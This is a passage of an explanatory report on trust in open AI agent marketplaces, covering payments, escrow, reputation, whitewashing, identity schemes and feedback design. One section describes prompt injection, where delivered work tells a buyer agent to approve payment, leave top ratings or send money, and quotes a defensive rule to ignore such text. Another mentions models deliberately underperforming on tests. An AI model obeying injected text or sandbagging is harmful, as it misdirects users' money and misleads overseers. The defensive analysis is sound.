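# Reputation, Staking, Attestation and Audits in Open Marketplaces of AI Agents

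## What an open agent marketplace is and why trust is hard there

An open agent marketplace is a market where anyone can list an AI agent for hire without a central operator's approval. An agent here is an AI system that acts and transacts on its own within limits its owner has set. The customers are often agents too, in which case a buyer agent pays a seller agent to do a job. Each agent has a principal, the person or organisation that controls it and gains from what it does. Typical purchases include a generated image, a clip of synthetic speech and a batch of marketing material, judging by *Features & Services*, the crypto exchange OKX's guide to its payment software.

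*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists four choices for an agent with a task: do the work alone, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, pass it to an outside agent it already trusts, or hire one it has never worked with. Open marketplaces make the last choice easy, but it is also the one where the buyer knows least about the agent doing the work.

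### One job from start to finish

Foreman is an agent that both buys and sells work on the marketplace OKX AI. It sells a research dossier on a crypto token for 0.5 USDT, or about 50 cents. (USDT is a stablecoin, a digital token whose price tracks the dollar.) In HackQuest's *Foreman*, its makers call it a general contractor. It hires specialist agents from the same marketplace, pays each one from its own wallet, and returns a single document with a receipt for every hire. In each hire, a buyer finds a seller, agrees terms, pays, receives the work and leaves feedback.

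A buyer finds a seller by searching a registry, a public list that gives each agent an identity, a description of its services and a place to collect ratings. OKX AI uses ERC-8004, a registry standard from the Ethereum blockchain. *Agent registration*, from the blockchain company Base, explains that a service can also use a registry to look up an agent that contacts it and confirm that the request comes from that agent.

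Then the two have to communicate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an AI application to outside systems such as a calendar, a document store or a customer database (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Agent2Agent (A2A) connects one agent to another. Google announced it in April 2025 and two months later handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026).

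The Agentic AI Foundation divides an A2A exchange into four parts. The buyer reads the seller's agent card, a file with the agent's name, abilities, web address and login method. It then opens a task, which has an ID and a state that both sides can follow. The two agents exchange messages, and the seller returns the finished product as an artifact. A2A's designers assume that the other agent is opaque, so the buyer can't see its model, tools, memory or plan. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists working together without access to each other's internal state as a goal, and sellers have good reason to want this, since their prompts and tools are trade secrets. But it means the buyer has to judge an unfamiliar seller by a card that the seller wrote.

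Payment comes in two main forms. Buyers can pay for quick, standard services through x402, a protocol that Coinbase and Cloudflare developed and that went live in May 2025. It revives 402, or "Payment Required", a web status code that engineers reserved in 1997. Hardly anyone used the code because, as Visa explains, fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic. With x402, the buyer requests the service and the server replies with code 402 and a price. The buyer then repeats the request with a signed payment and the server returns the result, so the buyer commits its money before seeing what it bought.

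For bigger jobs, or when the parties do not trust each other, payment can go into escrow, where a third party or a program holds it until the buyer's side accepts the job or gets a refund. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for this. The buyer opens a job and deposits the budget, and the seller submits the work. An evaluator (the person, program or AI that decides whether the seller did the job) then releases the money or sends it back. Only the evaluator can mark the job complete, but if the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer.

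That last rule favours the buyer, so sellers need a neutral evaluator at least as much as buyers do. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-8183* lets the buyer act as its own evaluator. A dishonest buyer could therefore take delivery, do nothing until the deadline passes, and keep both the work and the money.

Feedback comes last. A feedback record is one account's rating of, or report on, a seller agent. A reputation score is a number that the marketplace or anyone else computes from many feedback records to predict how the seller will behave. The next buyer may have little other information about the seller.

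### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Economists described two problems that can arise in open agent marketplaces long before AI agents existed. The first is adverse selection, which George Akerlof explained in 1970 using the example of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a "lemon" will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars would rather keep them.

In a hypothetical market for research dossiers, a careful dossier is worth $1.00 to the buyer and costs the seller $0.60 in computing and data fees. A sloppy one, mostly made up by a cheap model, is worth $0.10 and costs $0.05. There are 60 careful sellers and 40 sloppy ones, and their listings look alike. A buyer who picks at random can expect 0.6 × $1.00 + 0.4 × $0.10 = $0.64 of value. At a price of $0.62, for example, careful sellers make $0.02 per dossier and buyers gain $0.02 on average, so the market barely works.

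If ten more sloppy sellers join, the careful ones are 60 out of 110, and the expected value of a dossier falls to about $0.59. That is the most a buyer will pay, and it is less than a careful dossier costs to make, so the careful sellers leave. Buyers work out that only sloppy dossiers remain, and the price drops to 10 cents or less. The market loses the 40 cents of value that each careful job would have created.

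Moral hazard arises after the hire. Suppose the buyer has found a careful seller and pays it $0.80 up front. The seller makes a profit of $0.20 if it does honest work and $0.75 if it does sloppy work, which is worth only $0.10 to the buyer. The seller is able to do the job well, but once it has been paid it has no reason to.

Escrow helps only as far as the evaluator can spot bad work. If the evaluator catches a sloppy dossier with probability *d* and refuses payment, cheating earns the seller (1 − *d*) × $0.80 − $0.05 on average. This is less than the 20 cents from honest work only when *d* is above about 0.69. If the evaluator catches half of the sloppy dossiers, cheating still earns 35 cents a job, which is more than honest work earns.

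How high *d* can go depends on the work. Tomašev and colleagues put mathematical proofs and formally verified code at the easy-to-check end, where a machine can check the result and the buyer needs little trust in whoever produced it. Open-ended research is at the other end and needs either a trusted seller or expensive oversight. A dossier is much closer to open-ended research.

Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda of their own, though they also cite laboratory experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. Even a well-behaved model does not guarantee good work in a marketplace, because the agent works for a principal whose aims the buyer does not know. The principal picks the model, writes its instructions and decides how much computing to use on each job. An honest small model can still produce a poor dossier for a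 principal who chose it to save 55 cents.

### What changes when the seller is an AI agent

Online marketplaces for human freelancers face the same two problems and have long relied on ratings to manage them. Several of the conditions that make ratings useful are weaker with AI agents.

In a market for human work, the ten extra sloppy sellers would be ten people, but in an agent marketplace one principal can run ten copies of the same program under ten accounts. This is a Sybil attack, in which one principal poses as many independent participants. OKX charges nothing to register an agent and covers the network fee itself. Its instructions include a stock message assuring users who see five or more agents on their list that the agents are theirs and that nobody has broken into their wallet. Cheap accounts also make whitewashing easy, since a seller with bad ratings can drop the name and come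 back under a new one.

An agent's name is also a weak guide to what runs behind it. Unlike a plumber with twenty years of good reviews, an agent can be replaced overnight under the same name. Its principal can swap the model to cut costs or because the supplier has retired the old one, while keeping the same web address and ratings. The buyer cannot see the change, because A2A keeps the model out of view. Even the registration file can be edited under Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-8004*. Buyers can therefore end up choosing an agent based on ratings that a different model earned. This can hurt a buyer even if nobody meant any harm, since an ordinary upgrade that helps most jobs may spoil the one this buyer wants.

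Agents can also trade too fast for people to check each payment. Visa notes that they may transact thousands of times an hour, with money passing down chains of agents that pay other agents. Visa's totals come to about 14 cents per x402 payment, although its own text puts the average at a fraction of a cent. A person on $20 an hour costs 33 cents a minute, so one minute of human checking costs more than twice even the higher figure. OKX's payment software displays the charges for the user to confirm, which is workable for an occasional purchase but not for thousands. There is also no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong several links down the chain. Visa lists four parties who might be responsible (the person who set the task, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model, and the merchant) and finds that existing law does not clearly assign responsibility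 to any one of them.

The last difference, which has no good parallel in human freelancing, is that delivered work can contain instructions that the buyer agent mistakenly follows. The agent reads the work with a language model, often the same one that decides what to pay for next, and language models do not reliably separate text they should read from instructions they should follow. A dossier could contain a line telling the reader to approve the payment, leave a top rating or send money to another wallet. To guard against a version of this, OKX's instructions warn the buyer's software that agent names, service descriptions and written reviews come from other users, and that it should ignore anything in them that reads like an instruction. The precaution is sensible, but it is itself text that the model has to follow. The risk grows in longer chains. Tomašev and colleagues worry that when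 A hires B and B hires C, each agent may pass along whatever it receives unless a safety filter blocks it, so a small distortion at one link affects every agent further down the chain.

A buyer in this position can look for four kinds of evidence. A reputation is the record of a seller's past jobs, which shows how earlier customers fared. A stake is money that the seller deposits and can lose for misconduct, so its size shows how much the seller risks by cheating. An attestation is a signed statement, often from the hardware, that lets the buyer check which software ran or who controls the agent. An audit is a third party's examination of the agent or its operator against stated criteria, and it reports on things the buyer cannot inspect.

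### Marketplaces in 2026

OKX AI opened as a public beta on 30 June 2026, after a private trial with fifty early providers (Ramesh, *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, 2026). An OKX representative pitched it as "Upwork for Agents", after the freelancing site. The company's announcement in The Block, *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), describes two parts. In one, builders list agents with services and prices, and in the other, agents post work and pay when the results arrive. Payments for standard services settle per call, and those for complex services go through escrow.

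OKX's main selling point is that a seller keeps one identity and one reputation across all of this. That gives a buyer more history to check, but unless the score gives more weight to bigger jobs, a seller could build a good record on hundreds of one-cent calls and use it to win a single large escrow job.

OKX (2026) describes three roles in its task marketplace: a user agent that posts the job and reviews the work, a service provider that does it, and evaluator agents that vote if there is a dispute. The parties' agents negotiate over encrypted messages without asking their users at each step. OKX AI is not fully open. Anyone can register an identity without an ordinary OKX account, but the rules in HackQuest's *OKX.AI Genesis Hackathon*, a contest that OKX held in July 2026, required sellers to pass an internal review before they could go live. Buyers therefore have to trust OKX's review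 as well as the seller.

Virtuals, a crypto project for AI agents, includes an evaluator in every transaction, whereas OKX AI brings in evaluators only when somebody complains. Forkast's *The machine as buyer* lists the four phases of Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol as request, negotiation, transaction and evaluation. Virtuals staff also helped write ERC-8183. In the dossier example, OKX's arrangement is cheaper to run, but *d* can be no higher than the buyer's own chance of noticing that something is wrong. Virtuals' arrangement can achieve a higher *d* if the evaluator is competent and independent, but someone has to pay the evaluator for every job, even when the work is good.

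OpenSea, best known as a marketplace for digital collectibles, runs the most open of the three. According to OpenSea's *Agent tool registry (ERC-8257)*, any developer can register a tool for agents and charge for each call through x402, with no central platform in between. A tool is narrower than a hired agent because it is one web address that performs one action, which leaves little to negotiate. Developers can restrict who may call a tool, such as to subscribers or holders of a particular token. Those controls protect the developer, but buyers have to find some other way to learn whether the tool is any good. HODL FM's *OKX unveils Agent Payments Protocol* reports that Coinbase has a comparable directory, Agentic.market, where agents find and pay for services without first obtaining access keys.

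## Giving agents identities that are costly to abandon

A bad rating doesn't hurt a seller that can simply change its name. Online communities had this problem long before AI agents did. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) found that a good deal of cooperation can survive when new names are free, but that this leaves honest newcomers worse off.

### Why newcomers pay dues

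In their model, a large group of players meets in random pairs each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. After every round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Players can look up the full history of any name, but a player who takes a new name looks exactly like a newcomer.

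If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps players honest: cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the last round. The rule fails if new names are free, because a player can cheat, change names and be treated as a newcomer. The group could threaten to stop cooperating after a single offence, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end all cooperation.

A convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" does hold up. Newcomers cooperate, even though established players sometimes cheat them. In a large group where mistakes are rare, established players have to cheat newcomers with a probability of at least 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)) to deter whitewashing.

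If α is 0.1, a player lasts ten rounds on average, and the formula gives a 0.585 chance that veterans collect dues in a given round. Cheating a cooperator earns one extra point now, but the cheater has a 0.9 chance of surviving to the next round, where it must start again as a newcomer. If veterans are collecting dues in that round, the cheater loses 2 points when it meets a veteran (nine times in ten) and 1 point when it meets another newcomer, whom it could otherwise have exploited. That averages 1.9 points, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.585 × 1.9, or about 1 point, which cancels the gain.

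The average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. If a tenth leave, the payoff is about 0.95 instead of 1, a loss of 5%. If a quarter leave, the loss rises to 14%. Friedman and Resnick also prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better, so a marketplace with free names can't avoid this loss with a better rating system.

In the earlier dossier example, where the going rate is $0.80, sloppy work earns a seller 55 cents more than honest work. If new names are free, a newcomer's first job can pay at most 25 cents, which is 55 cents below the going rate (ignoring the chance that the seller leaves the market anyway). An honest newcomer loses 35 cents on that job and earns it back over the next two. At that price, a seller who cheats and renames every time makes 20 cents a job, the same as an honest veteran.

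This works only if the bad rating arrives before the next sale. An agent can serve many buyers at once. If it delivers ten sloppy dossiers before the first complaint appears, it gains $5.50 and loses one name, so the dues would have to cover the full $5.50.

A marketplace could also restrict newcomers to tiny jobs. Friedman and Resnick consider slow starts like this less efficient than a discount, because with a discount somebody else gains what the newcomer loses. But the restriction does limit how much a newcomer can steal.

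Dues could also vary with the amount of whitewashing. *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network*, a 2013 paper on file sharing, proposes a generous starting reputation when whitewashing is rare and a lower one as it spreads. It estimates how common whitewashing is from members who leave with less reputation than a newcomer could expect. This estimate misses a seller who builds an excellent record, cheats on one big job and leaves before the ratings arrive. Established sellers could also inflate it by opening and abandoning junk accounts, which would lower the starting reputation of new rivals.

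Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, apply the problem to AI agents and argue that a good reputation also increases the temptation to cheat, because it attracts more business and so gives the agent more to steal. In their model, a seller compares the future profits from keeping its current name with what it could steal at once plus what it could earn after starting again. A seller that starts again loses profits while it wins back customers, so changing names can be costly even where registration is free, as long as buyers are slow to trust a new name.

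### Charging for names, or issuing only one

A marketplace can charge an explicit fee for each new name. Friedman and Resnick like this in principle, since a fee only transfers money, whereas cheating against newcomers destroys value. They object that the same fee has to apply to everyone. In their example, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. With α at 0.1, a poor player's whole career is worth at most 10 points, so a fee above 10 keeps that player out. A fee below about 111 would not deter a rich player who stands to gain one point by cheating.

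Sharing the fees among members doesn't solve this. Members who leave early never get their money back, and others may stay only to collect a share. Agent marketplaces have a similar problem because job sizes vary. A seller of one-cent calls can't afford a fee large enough to deter cheating on a $500 job. A stake is less of a burden on honest sellers because they get it back, but someone has to decide who misbehaved.

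The other remedy is an identifier that each person can get only once. An issuer gives every applicant one name per "arena", such as a single marketplace, and the name need not reveal who the person is. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography with an envelope. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The issuer checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope too, and the carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter. The applicant now has a certified name that the issuer has never seen. Members can still use uncertified names, but nobody will trust those names.

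There are several objections, most of which Friedman and Resnick raise themselves:

- The issuer can guess who is who by watching when new names appear.
- People can borrow or buy someone else's real identity to get a second name.
- The issuer has to be a monopoly, or at least share its list with competitors.
- A wide arena makes bad records harder to escape, but it also links activities that people want to keep separate.

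With a permanent name, an honest mistake also counts against the holder forever unless the rules forgive it. In the model, punishment lasts one round. Ford and Strauss suggest issuing the names at "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each gets one online persona.

### What an agent's name can be tied to

Proofs that a person is unique do not work for software agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that operators can duplicate an agent's capabilities at almost no cost. Identity schemes therefore tie the agent to something outside it.

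| Tied to | What it proves | Cost of another identity | Privacy | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain key | The same key holder is acting | Nothing, or a small network fee | No real name needed | Anyone |
| Domain name | Control of the domain | A few dollars a year for a cheap domain; subdomains are free | Registrations are public | Anyone who can buy a domain |
| Credential for the principal | An issuer vouches for the principal | Another identity that the issuer accepts | The holder may be able to hide the name | Anyone the issuer will check |
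| Business verification | A known firm runs the agent | Usually another company | The verifier knows the firm | Firms that pass the checks |
| Delegated payment | A customer authorised the purchase | Another payment account | The payment provider knows the customer | Account holders |
| Proof of a unique human | One real person backs the agent | Another person's cooperation | Buyers don't see the name, but enrolment may need a body scan | People who can reach an enrolment site |

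**Blockchain keys.** ERC-8004 identities are controlled by blockchain keys, and each blockchain has its own registry. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, counts about 200,000 agents on more than 23 chains. Its author has one agent with three unrelated IDs and three separate scores. A seller with bad ratings can therefore start over on another chain. The proposal would let owners link their IDs to a single master identity, and penalties would stay on the master identity even if the owner later removed a link. But linking is voluntary, so a seller can leave out the chain where it cheated.

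**Domain names.** *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposed a directory of agents based on the domain name system, which browsers use to find websites. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to launch the service as an open standard. In the revised design, *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a registration authority sets a challenge that only someone who controls the domain can meet. It then issues one certificate for the domain and another for the current version of the agent, and records the event in a public log that nobody can alter without detection.

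Whoever controls a domain may not be the company its name suggests. Courtney and colleagues describe a payment agent that has to send $50,000 to a supplier and encounters an impostor with a look-alike domain and a valid web certificate. Sellers can add a legal entity identifier, an international company number, but the minimum registration does not require one. The owner of one domain can also create a thousand subdomains for free. A marketplace could count all subdomains of a domain as one seller, but this would group together unrelated customers of the same hosting company.

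A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder can show to others. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* gives a 2026 example in which Alice signs a credential that lets her agent trade up to $50,000 until a set time. The signature shows that the holder of Alice's key delegated this power. If that key is only a free blockchain account, the buyer still doesn't know who Alice is unless someone has checked her identity. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) explains how the holder can then prove a single fact, such as having passed an identity check, and keep the rest private.

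*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese design that splits the information linking agents to people between two bodies. One knows the person behind a reference code, and the other knows which agents belong to that code. The agent's credential shows only that it has a verified principal, so a buyer who sees nothing else can't tell whether two sellers have the same owner. The system also checks each person only once, however many agents they add, which makes it easier for a paid front man to lend his name to many agents.

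**Business verification.** Banks have to check who their customers are, and "know your agent" extends this to software. Gordon (2026), in *'Know your agent'*, reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began work in September on a way to recognise trusted agents across their networks. The pilots so far are narrow. One lets agents pay invoices that the buyer has already approved, according to Daly (2026) in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*. In another, a Hyundai Card agent managed a euro balance at J.P. Morgan under a signed mandate. In both, the firms already knew each other, whereas buyers in an open marketplace choose among strangers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also separates identity from reliability, since a credential can establish who is acting and with what authority, but not how well the agent works.

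Some agents never identify themselves. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent* that an agent working inside a customer's browser may be indistinguishable from the customer, and therefore recommends spending caps and fresh confirmations as well as identity checks.

**Delegated payment.** Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's permission as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction (*Provable Authority*, 2026). It now covers purchases made while the user is away, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets login standards, is using the protocol and a Mastercard scheme as starting points for common rules. These mandates mainly protect against purchases the customer never approved. They give a buyer little information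 about a seller, but a marketplace could use them to make fake customers more expensive, since each one would need a working payment account.

**Proof of a unique human.** World, a crypto project co-founded by Sam Altman, lets a verified person lend their World ID to agents. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that an agent can then prove that a unique person stands behind it without revealing who. Blockchain News adds that one person can back many agents and that websites can see they share a backer. Because a hundred fake accounts then count as one, this is the closest of the six to Friedman and Resnick's once-only identifier.

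The scheme is not open to everyone. World's app is available in more than 150 countries, but as of October 2026 the proof still required a visit to an Orb, the project's scanning device, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. A banned seller can also pay someone else to act as backer. The scheme suits companies poorly, since a firm with 500 employees could find 500 backers among them.

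*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends combining one root credential per human with a visible link from each agent to its principal. A reputation system could then disregard many endorsements that all trace back to one owner. I expect most marketplaces to adopt weaker measures.

### When the name changes hands

A durable identity is worth money, so people will sell it. *FuturICT* (2012) raised the possibility that someone could buy a pseudonym with a high reputation. ERC-8004 makes such sales easy because its identities are transferable tokens.

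Suppose a well-rated name can sell 100 dossiers at $0.80 each before bad ratings ruin it. A cheat who buys the name and does sloppy work makes a $75 profit. An honest buyer makes 20 cents per dossier and would have to sell 375 to earn as much, so the cheat can outbid any honest buyer who expects to sell fewer than that.

*Trustless Agents Plus* proposes a non-transferable master identity and acknowledges that this rules out resale and delegation by transfer. But the ban can't stop an owner from handing over the private key or selling the company that holds it. It also removes a reason for owners to behave well shortly before they leave the market. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which owners stay honest until they leave because they can then sell their names privately.

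It may be more practical to detect a sale and tell buyers. Under the Agent Name Service draft, the registration authority checks control of the domain again at every renewal and version change, and a monitor watches the domain's ownership record. If control has changed, the authority must revoke the old registration. *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a supplier buys a purchasing agent, keeps its software and domain, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. Sine, an executive at the domain seller GoDaddy, says the service would reveal changes of ownership. But if the supplier buys the whole company that owns the agent, the domain can stay registered to that company, and the draft's checks may miss the sale.

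### When the model changes under the name

The Agent Name Service requires a new version number and certificate for every software change. Ratings can follow the domain across versions, and the log shows when each version began. These records prove which version the seller declared. Sine says businesses will be able to verify that an agent's software matches its registered version, but the April draft leaves checks on the running software to future work.

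A stricter approach ties the agent's identity to a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a framework that puts a hash of the model's parameters and software version in the agent's identity document, so any change to the model voids the identity. Sellers who rent a model from another company usually can't compute that hash because they don't have the parameters. Even when the hash is correct, showing that the seller is running the matching file takes hardware evidence. If every update wipes out the agent's record, sellers also have a reason to put off security fixes.

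The marketplace also has to decide how much an agent's old record should count after its model changes. Suppose a seller did 200 jobs with its old model, 196 of them good, and has done 10 with a new one, of which only 6 were good. Pooling the two gives a score of 96%, which hides the recent failures. A full reset gives 60%, based on very few jobs. If each old job counts for a tenth of a new one, the score is 85%, which is a more useful warning, but the weight of one-tenth is arbitrary. Ideally the weight would depend on how much the agent changed, but the seller has a strong incentive to describe a new model as a minor patch.

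Resets create another way to whitewash. A seller with bad ratings could release a trivial update and come back unrated. To prevent this, the marketplace could discount good ratings after a change while keeping penalties at full weight, or apply the same entry requirements to each new version as to a newcomer.

Keeping separate records for each version of an agent and for its principal would be better still. Friedman and Resnick distinguish reputations that reveal skill from those that motivate good behaviour. An agent's skill depends largely on its software, while the principal usually decides whether to cheat on a job or swap in a cheaper model. A marketplace could therefore reset quality scores with each version but keep unpaid refunds, proven fraud and undeclared model changes on the principal's record.

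## Collecting feedback that says something about quality

Keeping separate records for each version of an agent helps buyers only if the ratings in those records reflect how the work turned out. Researchers have studied ratings on eBay, Amazon and freelancing sites for more than twenty years. They found that ratings affect what sellers earn, but that many unhappy buyers leave a good rating or none at all.

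### What a good record is worth

On eBay in the early 2000s, a buyer and seller could each rate the other +1, 0 or −1 after a sale. eBay counted the people who had left a seller positive ratings, subtracted those who had left negative ones, and showed the result on each of the seller's listings. Sellers with high scores tended to get better prices, but they may also have written better descriptions and answered emails faster, which could explain some of the difference.

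Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, separated the effect of a seller's score from that of his skill by having one dealer sell under several names. The dealer, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards and had a score above 2,000, with a single negative. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots, opened seven new accounts, and drew at random which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which under a new one. He listed the two lots in different weeks and gave each account its own page design, but the service was the same. Two pairs were dropped because he had entered different starting prices for the two lots.

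Swanson's established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. Taking unsold lots into account, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. The estimate is rough: its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 18%. Some of the premium may have come from past customers, who made up 17% of the bidders on the established account's lots and 11% on the others.

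In the dossier example, an 8.1% premium on an 80-cent job is worth 6.5 cents, while one sloppy job earns the seller an extra 55 cents. If losing the premium were the only penalty, the seller would have to lose it on nine later sales to make one sloppy job unprofitable.

The second experiment tested the effect of bad ratings. Using fictitious buyers, the researchers bought lots from three of their own new accounts and left each account one or two complaints that the item was not as described. In 35 further pairs, the accounts with complaints sold 40% of their lots and those without sold 46%, a difference well within chance. The accounts with complaints also got no lower prices. Bidders may have found the complaints suspicious, since they came from accounts with no history. But Resnick and colleagues think most bidders never saw them, because the listing showed only the net score and reading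 the comments took an extra click.

Those bidders missed useful information. In older eBay data that Resnick and colleagues cite, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no earlier complaints got a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of sales. With one earlier complaint, the rate was 2.5%, though that is only 7 sales out of 280. For sellers with 500 or more positive ratings, one old complaint made no detectable difference.

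Over a longer period, complaints do seem to hurt sellers. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found that a seller's weekly sales growth fell from 5% to -8% after the first negative rating. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and those about to leave received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. They may have stopped trying because they planned to quit, or the complaints may have driven them out. In either case, a buyer learns more from the last few ratings than from the lifetime score.

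### Counting the buyers who say nothing

The average eBay seller had 99.3% positive feedback and the median seller 100%, according to figures from Nosko and Tadelis (2015) that Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels cite in *Engineering cooperation*. But Dellarocas and Wood (2008) estimated that about 21% of eBay transactions left the buyer at least mildly dissatisfied. Much of the gap comes from buyers who leave no rating. Buyers are less willing to leave one after a bad experience, as Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) note in *Learning from Online Ratings*.

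Nosko and Tadelis therefore proposed "effective percent positive", which divides a seller's positive ratings by all of its sales, including unrated ones. Suppose sellers A and B have each done 200 jobs. A has 100 positive ratings and 1 negative, and B has 150 positive and 2 negative. The usual percentage puts A slightly ahead, at 99.0% against 98.7%, but the effective percentage is 50% for A and 75% for B. In a large experiment, eBay gave sellers with a high effective percentage better positions in search results, and buyers who saw those results were more likely to return to the site.

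An agent marketplace can calculate this wherever it has a complete list of paid jobs, such as those that go through its own escrow. But a program may leave no rating only because its owner never switched ratings on, so the marketplace should consider how often each buyer usually leaves one. A missing rating is a mild warning if the buyer rates 95% of its jobs, but uninformative if the buyer never rates anyone.

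### Fear of retaliation

eBay buyers also had a reason to keep quiet. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, studied about 700,000 transactions from a period when eBay published each rating immediately. When both sides left a bad rating, the seller's came second more than 85% of the time. Sellers typically answered a negative rating within a day and a positive one after three. The two ratings matched closely when the seller went second (a correlation of 0.88) and much less when the buyer did (0.35).

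Buyers cared about receiving bad ratings because about 65% of traders both bought and sold, and eBay combined the ratings they received in each role. eBay also deleted ratings if both sides agreed, so a seller could respond to a bad rating by giving the buyer one, then offer to have both deleted.

There are two obvious repairs. Under blind feedback, the site publishes neither rating until both are in or the deadline has passed. Under one-sided feedback, only the buyer rates. Bolton and colleagues found sites that had tried something similar:

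- MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, used blind feedback, and 18.7% of its buyers' ratings were negative, neutral or later withdrawn, compared with 1.4% on eBay in the US. Slower post or different customs in Brazil could explain some of this.
- RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, switched from open to blind feedback in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but the average rating barely moved and programmers received fewer ratings.
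- Amazon's German site effectively let only buyers rate. Sellers there reported feedback on about 41% of sales, roughly half the rate on eBay.

To compare the repairs, Bolton and colleagues had 192 students trade in a laboratory auction for 60 rounds. Sellers chose the quality of what they delivered, from 0 to 100%. Buyers paid automatically, so sellers had no honest reason to rate them negatively. Under eBay's old rules, the market achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. Adding a one-sided rating that the seller could not see raised this figure by 27%. Blind feedback raised it by 16%, which could be due to chance, and cut the share of buyers who left a rating from 80% to 68%.

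Ratings changed most for mediocre work. Buyers rated terrible goods harshly under every system, but they rated deliveries of 40% to 99% quality more harshly when retaliation was harder. Sloppy dossiers probably fall in that range, because a cheap model produces something that looks finished.

eBay added the one-sided rating in 2007, and the next year it stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) used the 2008 change as a natural experiment. Buyers' ratings of sellers improved afterwards, but sellers did not leave any faster, which suggests that existing sellers had started to try harder.

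### When every seller gets top marks

Ratings can lose their meaning even if nobody retaliates. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) studied an online marketplace where scores had risen sharply. Some of the rise came from happier customers, but at least 35% to 45% of it came from raters lowering their standards. *Reputation Inflation* (2022), by the same authors, finds that feedback grew more positive in five marketplaces.

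Average ratings rise, according to Filippas and colleagues, because raters do not want to harm the seller. A rating of 4 out of 5 does no damage when the average is 4.0, but it counts against the seller once the average reaches 4.8, so a kind rater gives 5 for the same work. That pushes the average up again and makes the next 4 more damaging.

The marketplace then added a new kind of feedback. Raters were candid while it was private, but once the marketplace made the new scores public, they began to inflate too. Blind feedback would not have prevented this, because raters were worried about harming the seller, not about retaliation. Marketplaces therefore face a trade-off, since a rating must be able to hurt sellers to discipline them, but raters are less candid when their scores can do harm.

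One remedy is to compare each rating with the same rater's other ratings, so that a 4 from a buyer who usually gives 5 counts as criticism. Another is to ask buyers factual questions, because kindness is less likely to affect their answers.

### Buying reviews

Some sellers pay for positive reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review and got the money back, often through PayPal. Amazon saw a real customer's purchase but could not see the refund.

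Average ratings, review counts and sales rose while sellers were recruiting fake reviewers. After they stopped, ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, especially for new products. This suggests that many of the sellers had poor products and were not just good newcomers trying to get noticed. Amazon deleted many of the fake reviews, but often too late to stop the seller from profiting.

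AI has removed one of the remaining obstacles to faking reviews, the work of writing something believable. *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (Yao, Viswanath and colleagues, 2017) showed that readers could not reliably tell restaurant reviews generated by a neural network from real ones, and found them about as useful. Today's models can produce thousands of different reviews in different voices for very little money, so a marketplace should not treat a detailed, well-written review as evidence that a job took place. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the sale of fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, but the ban is hard to enforce against the owner of an anonymous wallet.

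### Rules for an agent marketplace

The first rule should be that only an account that paid for a job can rate it, and only once. In 1996 eBay let any member rate any other, but by 2000 it had restricted ratings to completed transactions.

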